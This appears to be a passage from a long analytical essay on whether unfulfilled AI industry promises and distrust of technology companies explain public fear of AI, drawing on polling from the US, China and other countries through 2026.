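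Most of these promises are aimed at investors, officials and engineers, and the public may hear them quite differently. In 2017 a pupil of about sixteen told Audétat that machines would soon do everything, that his schooling would be useless and that he would have no job or place in society. Newspapers had been repeating an estimate by two Oxford economists that 47% of American jobs were at risk of automation. The pupil heard a threat in what an employer could take as a promise of lower costs. Nobody had promised people like him anything good from AI, so they can fear it without having been disappointed by it.

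### AI's earlier disappointments

AI has been through earlier cycles of high expectations and disappointment. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) starts in 1958, when the New York Times reported that the US Navy expected an early neural network to lead to a computer that could walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years. Critical government reports in Britain and the United States led to sharp funding cuts in the 1970s.

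Hopes rose again in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply rules written by human specialists. They worked badly in situations the rules didn't cover. By the end of the decade, businesses and policymakers in Germany had seen far less benefit than they expected, according to Hirsch-Kreinsen (2023) in *Artificial intelligence*. Many companies cut their AI research. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, she was advised to leave "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

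These slumps are known as AI winters. Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, finds the term misleading because AI is a group of technologies, many of which kept improving while money was short. Galanos also interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain, and many admitted they often had to exaggerate slightly to win funding.

In Mitchell's and Hirsch-Kreinsen's accounts of the AI winters, disappointed funders became sceptical that AI worked and stopped paying for it. Neither account describes a wave of fear. This counts somewhat against the broken-promise explanation, but the disappointed people were mostly officials and executives, and the systems were weak. AI has since become powerful, so a disappointed person today has much less reason to dismiss it.

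### The promises of 2023 to 2026

Most of the best-known recent promises come from the heads of three companies. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, was an early example. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as AI systems generally smarter than humans. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went further in a 2024 blog post, covered in Morris's (2024) *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, and again in 2025 in *The Gentle Singularity*. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, set out his hopes in *Machines of Loving Grace*, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind described his to CBS News. The most recent is Altman and Pachocki's (2026) plan for OpenAI, *Built for broad benefit*.

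| Date | Promise | Deadline | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2023 | Greater abundance, a much stronger economy, help with almost any cognitive task | None | OpenAI |
| September 2024 | Superintelligence | "A few thousand days" | Morris |
| October 2024 | 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine | 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" arrives | Amodei |
| April 2025 | An end to disease within reach, drug design in months or weeks | About 2035 for disease, none for drug design | CBS News |
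| June 2025 | AI that finds novel insights | 2026 | Altman |
| June 2025 | Robots that do tasks in the real world | 2027 | Altman |
| June 2025 | Abundant intelligence and energy | The 2030s | Altman |
| June 2026 | A personal AGI for everyone on Earth, and a chance for all to share in the prosperity | None | Altman and Pachocki |

The precise dates are mostly for what AI will be able to do, rather than for when people will benefit. Altman gave single years for insights and robots, but a whole decade for abundance. Altman and Pachocki say that AI may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, but don't say when everyone will have a share of the prosperity. Even when there is a deadline, it can be hard to hold anyone to it. If Altman's "a few thousand" days until superintelligence means two to five thousand, it is due between 2030 and 2038. Amodei's deadline for medical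 progress has no fixed date, because it falls five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. He thought that could happen as early as 2026, which would put the deadline between 2031 and 2036.

Many of these statements are also conditional. Amodei calls his essay a set of guesses about a world in which everything goes right, and the abundance Altman describes depends on "good governance". Such statements are closer to forecasts than to pledges, but listeners can easily miss the conditions, especially when the speaker is selling the product.

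It is unclear how many people heard the promises. *The Gentle Singularity* has about 7,400 upvotes and must have had far more readers, but most of the public probably knows such promises from television, advertisements or an employer. Someone whose manager said a chatbot would halve their paperwork may feel let down without having heard of Altman's essays.

The companies have started looking further ahead before fulfilling their earlier promises. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Altman was thinking about what comes after superintelligence, his first thoughts about "the next thing" in more than a decade.

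### What had arrived by late 2026

Altman's promise of novel insights came true on time, and on a much larger scale than his wording suggested. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, had been open since 1859. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain software for checking proofs, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). According to djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics were resolved within six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. AI has clearly become capable, but a proof about prime numbers doesn't reduce anyone's working hours.

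For working scientists, the benefits are real but more modest. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. In a forty-hour week, that means doing in about 33 hours what used to take forty, a productivity gain of about 21%. In June 2025, Altman wrote of scientists who said they were already two or three times as productive. Even doubling productivity would save twenty hours of a forty-hour week. Some heavy users may save that much, but the average reported saving is about a third of it.

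In medicine, the results are still early. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) presents proteins designed with a general-purpose model, some of which appeared to bind to their targets in laboratory tests. OpenAI put the success rate at 11% (UA.News, 2026). That is impressive for a model that wasn't built for biology, but a protein can bind to its target and still be useless or harmful as a drug. Hassabis's drug company, Isomorphic Labs, was testing cancer drugs in preclinical trials in February 2026 and hoped to reach clinical trials by the end of the year (Fortune, 2026). Hassabis has until about 2035 to keep his promise, so it isn't broken, which is consistent with Amodei's admission that the industry has yet to deliver.

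Altman and Pachocki also want AI to help people learn new skills. Three randomised trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 gave very different results:

- Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) found that eight weeks of teacher-led use raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations. That would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.
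- Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, found small gains in 18 Tennessee middle schools that used Khan Academy's lessons with an AI tutor. The gains were similar to those without the tutor, which students seldom used.
- Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, found that access to a tutor lowered final grades at an American university by 0.37 standard deviations. That would move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

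The difference may come more from how teachers and students used the tutors than from what the software could do. A company could truthfully advertise the first result even though a student in the third trial would have good reason to feel cheated.

Altman's general-purpose robots aren't due until 2027, but driverless cars have been due for years. In 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million fully self-driving Teslas within about a year, which Mitchell lists among the failures of 2020. By November 2026 Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's finding that, over more than 270 million miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That benefit is large, but it came years late and from a different company. California had also just barred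 Waymo's cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure.

Shared abundance is the hardest promise to find in the figures. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, but Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) attributes the upward revision to consumer spending and to business investment fuelled by the AI build-out. Building data centres raises output whether or not the AI inside them helps anyone. Productivity is a better guide, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) reports that output per hour rose 2.1% over the year, at the low end of its range for the past two years. At that rate, productivity would take about 33 years to double.

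Workers' share of the economy is shrinking. According to the International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 was on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Workers' income can still grow while their share falls. If total income grew by 4% and the workers' share slipped from 50% to 49.6%, their income would grow by about 3.2% and everyone else's by 4.8%. Workers would be better off but could still feel relative deprivation. It is unclear how much of the decline is due to AI, since many other things affect how income is divided.

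### Why benefits lag behind capability

People and organisations change more slowly than software, which can improve in months. The blogger thezvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, suspects that big productivity gains were hard to see in 2025 mostly because people don't try things and don't know what is possible. Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski (2024), in *Promises and Myths of Artificial Intelligence*, add that a digital technology brings benefits only when the organisation around it changes too. An AI model that drafts a nurse's notes saves little time if the hospital still makes the nurse type them into an old records system. Similarly, Altman and Pachocki note that electricity spread unevenly through rural America and did not transform every household overnight.

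Another reason is that speeding up one stage of a job leaves the others as slow as before. Amodei compares intelligence to pilots in an air force, where hiring more pilots is little use if there are no planes. Suppose a drug takes ten years, three for design and seven for testing. If AI makes the design stage 36 times faster, cutting it to one month, the drug still takes just over seven years, only 29% less than before. Codreanu and colleagues found signs of such a bottleneck. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25% who said it had shrunk.

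Amodei expects the later stages to speed up too. He argues that many clinical trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any effect. He points out that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. His argument is good for drugs that work very well, but weaker for treatments meant to prevent disease or slow ageing, where even a large benefit can take years to show. Amodei recognises this problem for ageing and hopes that better laboratory models and simulations will reduce the need for long trials.

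AI can also produce benefits that go to someone else. If a company uses AI to handle twice as many insurance claims with the same staff, its owners may gain a great deal and its clerks nothing. Altman conceded in a February 2025 essay, covered in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman pledges more openness as OpenAI works toward AGI* (2025), that technology improves health and prosperity on average but does not by itself make people more equal. He suggested, among other things, giving everyone a "compute budget", an allowance of computing power.

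The harms, on the other hand, are often easy to see. Axios reported in September 2026 that the backlash against AI had until then centred on lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres. A family will notice a data centre next door, but if it helps a chemist find a drug ten years later, they will probably never make the connection.

The companies therefore have to sell AI to people who find it only modestly useful, while many of their own staff are alarmed by it. Axios points out that almost any pitch sounds suspicious. When the companies say that today's AI will transform people's lives, many people doubt it because of their own experience, and when they say that future AI will be vastly more powerful, people ask why they are racing to build it. Users' view of today's AI fits the evidence fairly well, since a tool can help with emails and searches and still be far from ending disease.

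Users also tend to judge AI by what it has done for them recently, while builders judge it by what unreleased models can do and where the trend is heading. Both can be right, and better products won't necessarily bring them into agreement, because the builders' models keep improving too.

### Measuring the promise gap

A simple measure of the promise gap is the share of the promise that a person hasn't received:

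gap = (promised − received) ÷ promised

Suppose two clerks in the same office use the same AI model, and it saves each of them three hours a week. Maria's manager had told her to expect ten hours, so her gap is (10 − 3) ÷ 10, or 70%. Daniel had expected only two, so his gap is (2 − 3) ÷ 2, or −50%, which is negative because he got more than he expected. If disappointment drives fear, Maria should be more frightened than Daniel.

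A better product may not narrow Maria's gap. If a new version saves her six hours but the advertisements now promise twenty, her gap is still (20 − 6) ÷ 20, or 70%. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman describes expectations rising in the same way on a larger scale, as people quickly go from amazement at a well-written paragraph to wondering when AI will write a novel.

The gap can exceed 100% if AI leaves someone worse off. A student who expected the gain measured in Sierra Leone but suffered the loss measured at the American university would have a gap of (0.26 + 0.37) ÷ 0.26, or about 242%.

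The measure doesn't work when a promise has no date, and even a dated promise is hard to measure before its deadline. By December 2026, about a sixth of Hassabis's decade had passed. Suppose someone thinks AI has delivered 5% of the medical progress he described. The gap is 95% measured against the whole promise, but 70% if a sixth of the progress should have arrived by now. Medical progress doesn't arrive at a steady rate, though, because a drug helps hardly anyone until regulators approve it. For a personal AGI with no deadline, there isn't even a rough schedule, so if a critic says that nothing has arrived and the company replies that nothing is due, the formula can't show who is right.

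It also fails when people don't notice a benefit. Waymo's figures imply that its cars would have had 18 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 100. The people spared from the other 82 crashes don't know who they are, so they would count their benefit as zero, while a driver stuck behind a stalled robotaxi notices the delay immediately. Unnoticed benefits should count when judging whether a company kept its word but not when explaining how people feel about AI, so the two calculations can give opposite answers.

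The formula doesn't work for someone who was promised nothing, like Audétat's pupil, because it would mean dividing by zero. Memory can also distort the result, since Brown and Michael observe that people often revise their earlier expectations to fit the way things turned out. If Maria grows to dislike her AI model, she may remember being promised fifteen hours instead of ten, which would raise her measured gap from 70% to 80% even though neither the promise nor the product had changed. To avoid this, researchers would have to record what people expect before they start using AI.

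## Lost trust in technology companies and differences between countries

The broken-promise explanation requires that people who feel short-changed by AI also stop trusting the companies behind it. A blogger, an economist and the head of an AI company have each given a prominent account of Americans' hostility to AI that involves such a loss of trust, or something close to it. They disagree about who let the public down and when.

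### Smith, Krugman and Amodei

In *Why Americans fear the AI future* (2023), the economics blogger Noah Smith argued that Americans had spent much of the previous four decades without the fast, broad income growth that technology once brought. In his view, this led them to see the economy as closer to zero-sum, with one person's gain being another's loss, and so to expect any powerful new technology to create more winners and more losers. Smith believes this has made Americans overlook the possibility that AI could reverse the pattern.

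Some people describe their fears in these terms. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* asked an open question about the next five years, and roughly one in five of those who answered mentioned lost jobs or the concentration of wealth. One young man predicted that capitalists would make higher profits "that they are unlikely to share".

Smith's account doesn't require anyone to distrust a technology company. A worker could think OpenAI's executives are honest and still expect the gains to go to shareholders. The account also doesn't require a company to have promised anything, because people may be comparing their wage growth with their parents'. In the five-step chain, it goes almost directly from shortfall to danger, and the danger is losing out rather than dying.

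The economist Paul Krugman, in *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, puts more of the blame on the companies. He thinks they had lost the public's trust before AI became popular, partly because of the harm done by social media and partly because of "enshittification", the way online services get worse as their owners try to make more money from them. Many people also feel that companies are forcing AI on them. Employers press staff to use it, partly because financial markets reward companies that adopt it quickly, and Google put AI into its search engine without a way to opt out. People also associate AI with very rich men and expect it to make them richer. Data centres are a visible reminder of AI's downsides. In a poll Krugman cites, 57% of Americans would oppose one in their neighbourhood and 14% would support it.

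Of the three accounts, Krugman's comes closest to the chain, but much of what he describes is a loss rather than a broken promise. Someone who preferred the old Google search can resent the new one without remembering anything Google promised. People can also resent a tool that works well if they feel forced to use it, though it is unclear how many feel that way. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (June 2026) found that 79% of voters felt they controlled technology rather than the other way round, the same share as nearly thirty years earlier.

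In the August 2026 post that Willison reproduces, Amodei called the problem "a crisis of trust" and said that ordinary people always suspect companies, governments and the technology industry of "cooking up some new way to screw them over". He thinks the causes go back decades and AI is only the latest case. He also thinks an advertising campaign would fail because most people now find the claim that AI will cure cancer deceptive. In his view, AI companies will have to actually cure it.

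If Amodei is right that the distrust is decades old, the AI companies' undelivered promises cannot have started it, although they may have prolonged it. His remedy, curing cancer, might still restore trust, even if the lack of a cure didn't cause the distrust. People may also be partly right to suspect that AI will make a few companies very powerful. According to Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, Amodei, the chief executive of an AI company, conceded that AI tends to concentrate power because models improve as companies put more resources into them.

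The sharpest disagreement is over warnings from the industry. Krugman lists them first among his causes, and his main example is Amodei's 2025 forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment as high as 20% within one to five years. He thinks AI companies made such forecasts partly to impress investors. Amodei denies that warnings from him or other AI leaders are the main cause. He says that his essays give equal space to benefits and that the gloomy parts get clipped for social media. Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026) reports that he was responding to critics who blamed his messaging, so he has an obvious interest in this answer. Smith mentions in passing that some people in technology expect AI to attack or destroy the human race, but he looks to the economy for the source of Americans' pessimism.

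If Krugman is right about the warnings, many people fear AI because they believe what the companies say about it. Distrust would weaken that effect, because someone who thinks Amodei is a liar has less reason to accept his forecast about jobs. Both of Krugman's explanations can apply to the same person only if that person believes the companies selectively, dismissing their promises as salesmanship and treating their warnings as admissions. That is a natural way to listen to a seller, but it means that distrust alone can't produce the fear.

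### When trust in technology companies fell

Most of the decline in trust in technology companies came before the current AI boom. The Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2010 whether these companies have a positive effect on the way things are going in the country. In telephone polls, 68% said yes in 2010 and 71% in 2015, but Pew's *Americans have become much less positive about tech companies' impact* (2019) put the figure at 50%, after similar declines in both parties.

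Pew then moved the question online. Its *From Businesses and Banks to Colleges and Churches* (2024) gives online results of 58% in summer 2019, 52% in 2021, 49% in 2022 and 53% in January 2024. The 2019 telephone and online polls were only weeks apart, so the eight-point difference between them almost certainly comes from the method. On the telephone, 13% volunteered that the effect was mixed or neutral, whereas the online results contain only positive, negative and missing answers. Comparing the telephone result of 71% with the online result of 53% therefore understates the fall. Subtracting eight points from the 2024 result gives a rough guess of about 45% for a telephone poll that year.

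Krugman uses the same series to show that goodwill towards technology companies had disappeared by 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. Most of the decline had happened by 2019. This timing supports his and Amodei's view that the distrust is older than the AI boom, and it rules out AI promises made in 2023 or later as the original cause.

An earlier kind of broken promise could still be responsible, but the complaints Pew recorded at the time were mostly about power rather than about getting too little from a product. In 2018, 55% of Americans said that technology companies had too much power and influence, and 72% thought it likely that social media sites deliberately censored political views. Politics also seems to explain much of what happened next. The share of Republicans who saw a positive effect from technology companies fell from 58% in 2019 to 38% in 2021 and recovered to 49%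 by 2024, while the opinions of Democrats, who were using the same products, hardly changed.

By another measure, trust kept falling into the AI boom. Gallup found that confidence in large technology companies fell from 32% in 2020 to a record low of 20% in June 2026. But Americans have little confidence in most institutions. Axios' *America's trust in institutions keeps tanking* (2026) reports an average of 27% for the 14 that Gallup has tracked since 1993. Confidence was 17% for both newspapers and big business in general, and 9% for Congress (Gallup, 2026). These results fit Amodei's broad claim that people distrust companies and governments alike. Because newspapers and Congress are also distrusted but never promised abundance from AI, the results also suggest that technology companies' own promises explain less of the distrust in those companies than the decline alone would imply.

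Americans also don't seem to feel that technology in general has failed them. In early 2026, YouGov asked respondents to rate the effect of several technologies on their own lives (*Technology and Its Effects*, 2026).

| Technology | Positive effect on own life | Negative effect on own life |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computers | 72% | 5% |
| The internet | 72% | 8% |
| Smartphones | 65% | 13% |
| Social media | 35% | 30% |
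| AI | 30% | 26% |

Social media's poor rating supports Krugman's view that it damaged the technology industry's reputation. The other results weaken Smith's argument but don't refute it, since someone can love their smartphone and still resent that their wages have barely risen. AI already has nearly as many detractors as social media, but many people have not yet had much to be disappointed by, since 35% said its effect on them was neither positive nor negative and 9% weren't sure.

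### Opinion of AI since 2021

If distrust of technology companies drives hostility to AI, the two should tend to rise and fall together. The Living Library's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reproduces Pew's figures on concern about AI in daily life, and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports results from its surveys with Bentley University.

| Year | Technology companies have a positive effect (Pew) | More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | AI does more harm than good (Bentley-Gallup) |
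| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 52% | 37% | – |
| 2022 | 49% | 38% | – |
| 2023 | – | 52% | 40% |
| 2024 | 53% | 51% | – |
| 2025 | – | 50% | 31% |
| 2026 | – | 52% | 39% |

Between 2022 and 2024, concern about AI rose by 13 points while opinion of technology companies improved slightly. This is evidence that distrust was not the main cause of the rise, although people who already distrusted the companies may have reacted most negatively to ChatGPT.

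Disappointment with AI itself also doesn't fit the timing. Nearly all of the increase in Pew's series came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when few people had had time to feel let down by promises that companies had only just made. The polling company Ipsos (2026) describes a similar pattern in its surveys around the world, with a sudden shift in attitudes between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT arrived, and little change since. Prominent warnings about extinction also appeared in the first half of 2023, so the effects of ChatGPT and of the warnings are hard to separate.

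Amodei's forecast about jobs had no visible effect on general concern, which was 51% in 2024, the year before he made it, and 52% in June 2026, when Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults. But in Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago* (2026), the share expecting AI to mean fewer jobs over the next twenty years rose from 64% to 71%. Bentley-Gallup's figure for the next ten years rose from 73% to 79% in one year. These increases are roughly consistent with warnings about jobs having changed people's minds about jobs, though news of layoffs could have had the same effect.

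In the Bentley-Gallup surveys, the share of people who think AI does more harm than good fell by nine points from 2023 and then rose by eight. That doesn't look like growing disappointment, because the share should have risen steadily if people became more hostile each time a promise failed. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly improved for two years before falling from 31% to 27% in 2026.

Young adults fit the broken-promise explanation better. Their concern about AI has kept rising, according to McClain and Park's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). The national average has held steady, but Pew Research Center's *Young adults' worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) shows large changes within age groups. Among people under 30, the share more concerned than excited rose from 29% in 2022 to 55% in 2026. Among those aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% in 2023 to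 47%.

Gallup found that, in one year, the share of adults under 30 with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%, while the share who said AI does more harm than good rose from 36% to 47%. Among the American trends, this is the best support for a link between distrust and perceived danger. But over the same year, the share of young adults who expected AI to reduce jobs rose from 62% to 75%. A graduate looking for a first job has good reason to dislike AI and distrust the employers who use it, even if no one promised them anything.

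Americans' growing use of AI has not made them like it more. Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026) reports that in a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, chatbot use had risen from 33% to 49% in two years, yet only 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next twenty years, while 40% expected a negative effect. According to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), 59% didn't trust companies to manage AI responsibly and 67% didn't trust the government to regulate it. Many people who distrust the companies therefore also doubt that the government will restrain them, which gives them more reason to think AI is dangerous.

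Americans are also more hopeful about medicine than Amodei supposes. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 adult citizens, of whom 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next ten years and 42% a negative one. But 57% expected it to have a positive effect on medical research, compared with 19% for the economy and 14% for household utility costs. At least 40% of respondents must therefore have expected AI to help medical research without expecting it to be good for the country overall. Helping research is a weaker claim than curing cancer, but these people expect at least some progress towards the medical promise and do not seem to regard it as a deception.

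### Richer countries are more worried

People in poorer countries tend to be more optimistic about AI. Economics Observatory, a British website that explains economic research, compared national incomes with polling that Ipsos conducted for Stanford University's 2025 AI Index. In every country with a GDP per person below about $36,000, adjusted for local prices, people expected AI to bring more benefits than drawbacks. The United States and rich European countries such as Switzerland and Norway were among the most cautious. Singapore was a clear exception, both rich and optimistic.

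Another study, of 14,000 workers in 31 countries, also found less optimism about AI's economic effects in more developed countries. Its possible explanations, none of which involves broken promises, are that poorer countries can use AI to make up for missing skills, that workers in rich countries know more about the dangers of information technology, and that today's AI automates the service jobs that are more common in rich countries.

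Smith's account differs slightly, predicting that optimism should depend on how fast ordinary incomes have grown rather than how high they are. Low incomes and fast growth often go together, but Brazil is much poorer than the United States and has grown slowly for years. IT-Online lists Brazil among the five most worried of the 25 countries in Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, along with the United States, Italy, Australia and Greece. In each of the five, about half of adults were more concerned than excited, compared with a median of 34% across all 25 countries. Brazil, Italy and Greece fit Smith's account well.

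Australia doesn't fit the broken-promises explanation, because its economy grew for almost three decades without a recession before the pandemic. But it shares a language with the United States, and Economics Observatory notes that other English-speaking countries are nearly as worried about AI as America is. That pattern would make sense if people were absorbing American warnings and news about AI, regardless of what had happened to their own wages.

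Italy is weaker evidence than it first appears. In surveys from the winter of 2019 to 2020, 70% of Italians who gave an opinion said AI was good for society, compared with 54% of Poles. By then, Italian incomes had been stagnant for about two decades, while Polish incomes had grown rapidly. Slow growth may have made Italians receptive to later bad news about AI, but it had not yet made them pessimistic about it.

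Those figures come from *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence* (Rice and Wu, 2025), one of the more direct tests of the link between distrust and opinion of AI. Rice and Wu analysed a Pew telephone survey of 32,330 adults in 20 economies. Respondents rated how far they trusted the government, the military, the news media, scientists and business leaders to do what is right for their country. Rice and Wu averaged these ratings into a score from 1 to 4 and tested whether it predicted people saying AI was good for society. They controlled for sex, age, education, religiousness, views of science, science news and the economy where each person lived.

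More trusting people were more likely to approve of AI. Each extra point of trust multiplied the odds of calling AI good for society by 1.66, which would raise a 50% chance of approval to about 62%. When Rice and Wu analysed the 20 economies separately, the link was statistically significant in all but India, South Korea and Taiwan, which were all among the five most enthusiastic about AI. Trust in business leaders had the strongest link with approval and trust in the military had none, which suggests that the pattern reflects more than general contentment.

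But the effect is small. Trust accounted for about 1.3% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. A person's view of science was a slightly better predictor, and the full model explained only about 14% of the variation in opinion. The survey also measured trust in business leaders in general rather than in technology companies, and it took place almost three years before ChatGPT. It supports Amodei's claim that older distrust can affect how people view AI, but it can't show what AI companies' own promises have added.

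Political systems may matter too. Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, combined a survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries with a 0-to-10 democracy index. People in more democratic countries accepted AI less, thought it less trustworthy and trusted it less. Kiss and Rosa-García then controlled for national income and for people's sex, age, education, knowledge of AI, confidence in using it and any training in it.

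| Outcome | Change per extra point of democracy, no controls | Change with all controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acceptance of AI | −0.133 | −0.046 |
| Perceived trustworthiness of AI | −0.173 | −0.068 |
| Trust in AI | −0.179 | −0.044 |

The controls removed between 60% and 75% of each relationship. What remained was statistically significant for acceptance and trustworthiness but not for trust. With all the controls, a democracy score five points higher, about the difference between a partly authoritarian system and a full democracy, is associated with ratings only 0.2 to 0.3 points lower on a seven-point scale. The pattern survived when Kiss and Rosa-García left out China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, and when they used democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom could have affected politics. But the full model estimates the effects of 11 factors from 47 countries,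 about four countries per factor, so a coincidence could easily look like a pattern. Some of the controls, such as having taken a course in AI, are also questionable, because people who already like AI are probably more willing to take one.

Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people who are used to unexplained decisions may object less to opaque machines. Alternatively, citizens of democracies may hear more about companies' failures because their press is freer, and may feel freer to complain to pollsters. In that case, people elsewhere might be just as disappointed without surveys showing it.

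### Enthusiasm and fear in China

China is the most striking contrast with the United States. In a 2018 survey that Smith cites, 65% of Chinese people thought AI would create jobs rather than destroy them, compared with 23% of Americans. In a 2025 survey, 69% of people in China and 35% in the United States said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, according to The Star's *Where are China's AI doomers?*

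The Star's explanation, from a New York Times report, partly supports the idea that people like a technology when they benefit from it. Chinese companies have focused on practical uses, such as driverless taxis and medical chatbots that help patients avoid hospital queues, and most of the leading models are free. China has also modernised so quickly that many people associate new technology with a better life, the reverse of Smith's argument. Some parents let their children use AI toys because they trust the government to keep out anything harmful.

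Another part of the explanation, separate from AI's benefits, is that people in China may hear far less about how AI has fallen short. The government promotes AI heavily, censors have removed posts about self-driving car crashes, and China allows no independent trade unions, which have been among AI's loudest critics in the West.

Zilan Qian, writing in Asterisk, doubts that the enthusiasm means what it appears to. In the late 1990s, China exposed its state-owned companies to market competition and let many collapse. By the end of 1999, over 24 million state-sector workers had lost their jobs. In one industrial district of Shenyang, in the northeast, half of the 300,000 industrial workers lost theirs. Work units had also provided housing, medical care, pensions and childcare, so these workers lost much more than wages. Government help was too small, and some of it never reached the people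 it was for.

Meanwhile, the economy of the Pearl River Delta in the south grew almost eightfold in a decade. Because some people were getting rich while others lost everything, many concluded that the losers were lazy or unskilled, and the state encouraged people to see the upheaval as inevitable. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the resulting attitude a "last bus" mentality, in which people rush to seize each new opportunity because they fear it will be the last. Qian sees the same rush in the crowds who learned English around 2000, the millions who later studied programming, and the more than 250,000 people who paid for basic AI courses in 2023. In 2026, people queued outside technology companies to have engineers install an AI agent called OpenClaw on their phones, despite official warnings about its security.

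On this view, people may give pollsters the same answer, that AI has more benefits than drawbacks, either because they enjoy using it or because they believe that anyone who doesn't master it will become unemployable. Questions about trust are also ambiguous, since a person may trust AI's output or only trust that it will bring opportunities they feel they can't miss. Qian cites figures of 95% for willingness to accept AI and 49% for the belief that it will replace jobs, and thinks many people embrace it because they see it as a threat. Someone can also believe that AI is good for the nation and bad for them personally. Qian accepts that some of the enthusiasm is real, especially among people who prospered in the 1990s, but argues that surveys can't measure how much.

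The objection seems right about the surveys, since excitement and fear can coexist. Ipsos found that, on average across 32 countries, 56% of people under 35 were excited about AI and 52% were nervous about it, so at least 8% must have been both. It is harder to show that the layoffs of the 1990s are the reason. They were concentrated in the northeast, which had about 8.5% of China's population, and although Qian says the mentality later spread across regions and classes, most people in China have no personal memory of the layoffs. India was even more positive than Singapore or South Korea in Rice and Wu's data, and it didn't have the same history. One way to test Qian's idea would be to ask people whether they would be relieved if AI progress stopped for everyone, since people who only fear being left behind should say yes.

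If Qian is right, China is also a difficult case for the broken-promise explanation. The work unit had promised security from birth to death, and workers who lost it suffered a far worse betrayal than people disappointed by a chatbot. One miner said he had never imagined that the enterprise would take advantage of him. Yet Qian describes people hurrying to adopt new technology because they believed no one could stop the change, whereas Americans who campaign to pause AI believe that someone can. The same sense of betrayal might therefore lead to protest in one country and anxious adoption in another.

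### From disapproval to catastrophe

None of these comparisons between countries measures how many people expect a catastrophe, because whether someone approves of AI doesn't tell us whether they fear extinction. According to GZERO Media (2026), just over a third of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. Their concern could be mostly about jobs.

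In the United States, disapproval of AI and fear of extinction may have risen and fallen together. Concern about AI ending the human race was lower at the end of 2024 and was back up by spring 2026, similar to the dip and recovery in Bentley-Gallup's figures on harm. But there are too few readings to establish a pattern, and Pew's measure of concern had no such dip. Even a close match wouldn't show which came first, because people who expect extinction have a strong reason to say that AI does more harm than good.

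Researchers may not yet have tested the whole chain in one study. Rice and Wu measured trust and approval, but not what people had expected AI to do for them or whether they feared extinction. More surveys comparing countries probably won't settle the question, because countries differ in income, growth, democracy, censorship and exposure to American news all at once, and there are too few countries to separate the effects. Studies within one country have a better chance, since people there can share a government, a press and an economy but differ in what AI has done for them.

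## How low perceived benefit and distrust raise perceived danger

Disappointment and distrust can only lead people to expect a catastrophe if they first make AI seem more dangerous. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people judge the dangers of technology, mostly by asking about nuclear power, chemicals and medicines. Their work suggests that people may see more danger in a technology because they see little benefit in it, or because they distrust whoever controls it. The experimental evidence that low perceived benefit raises perceived danger is weaker than one might expect.

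### The affect heuristic

Useful technologies can be safe or dangerous, but useless ones are rarely very dangerous, because people ban or abandon those that are. Across real technologies, risk and benefit should therefore rise together, if anything. But people usually rate riskier technologies as less beneficial. *The inverse relation between risks and benefits* cites an early study in which people rated motorcycles and nuclear power as risky and of little benefit, but antibiotics and vaccinations as safe and beneficial.

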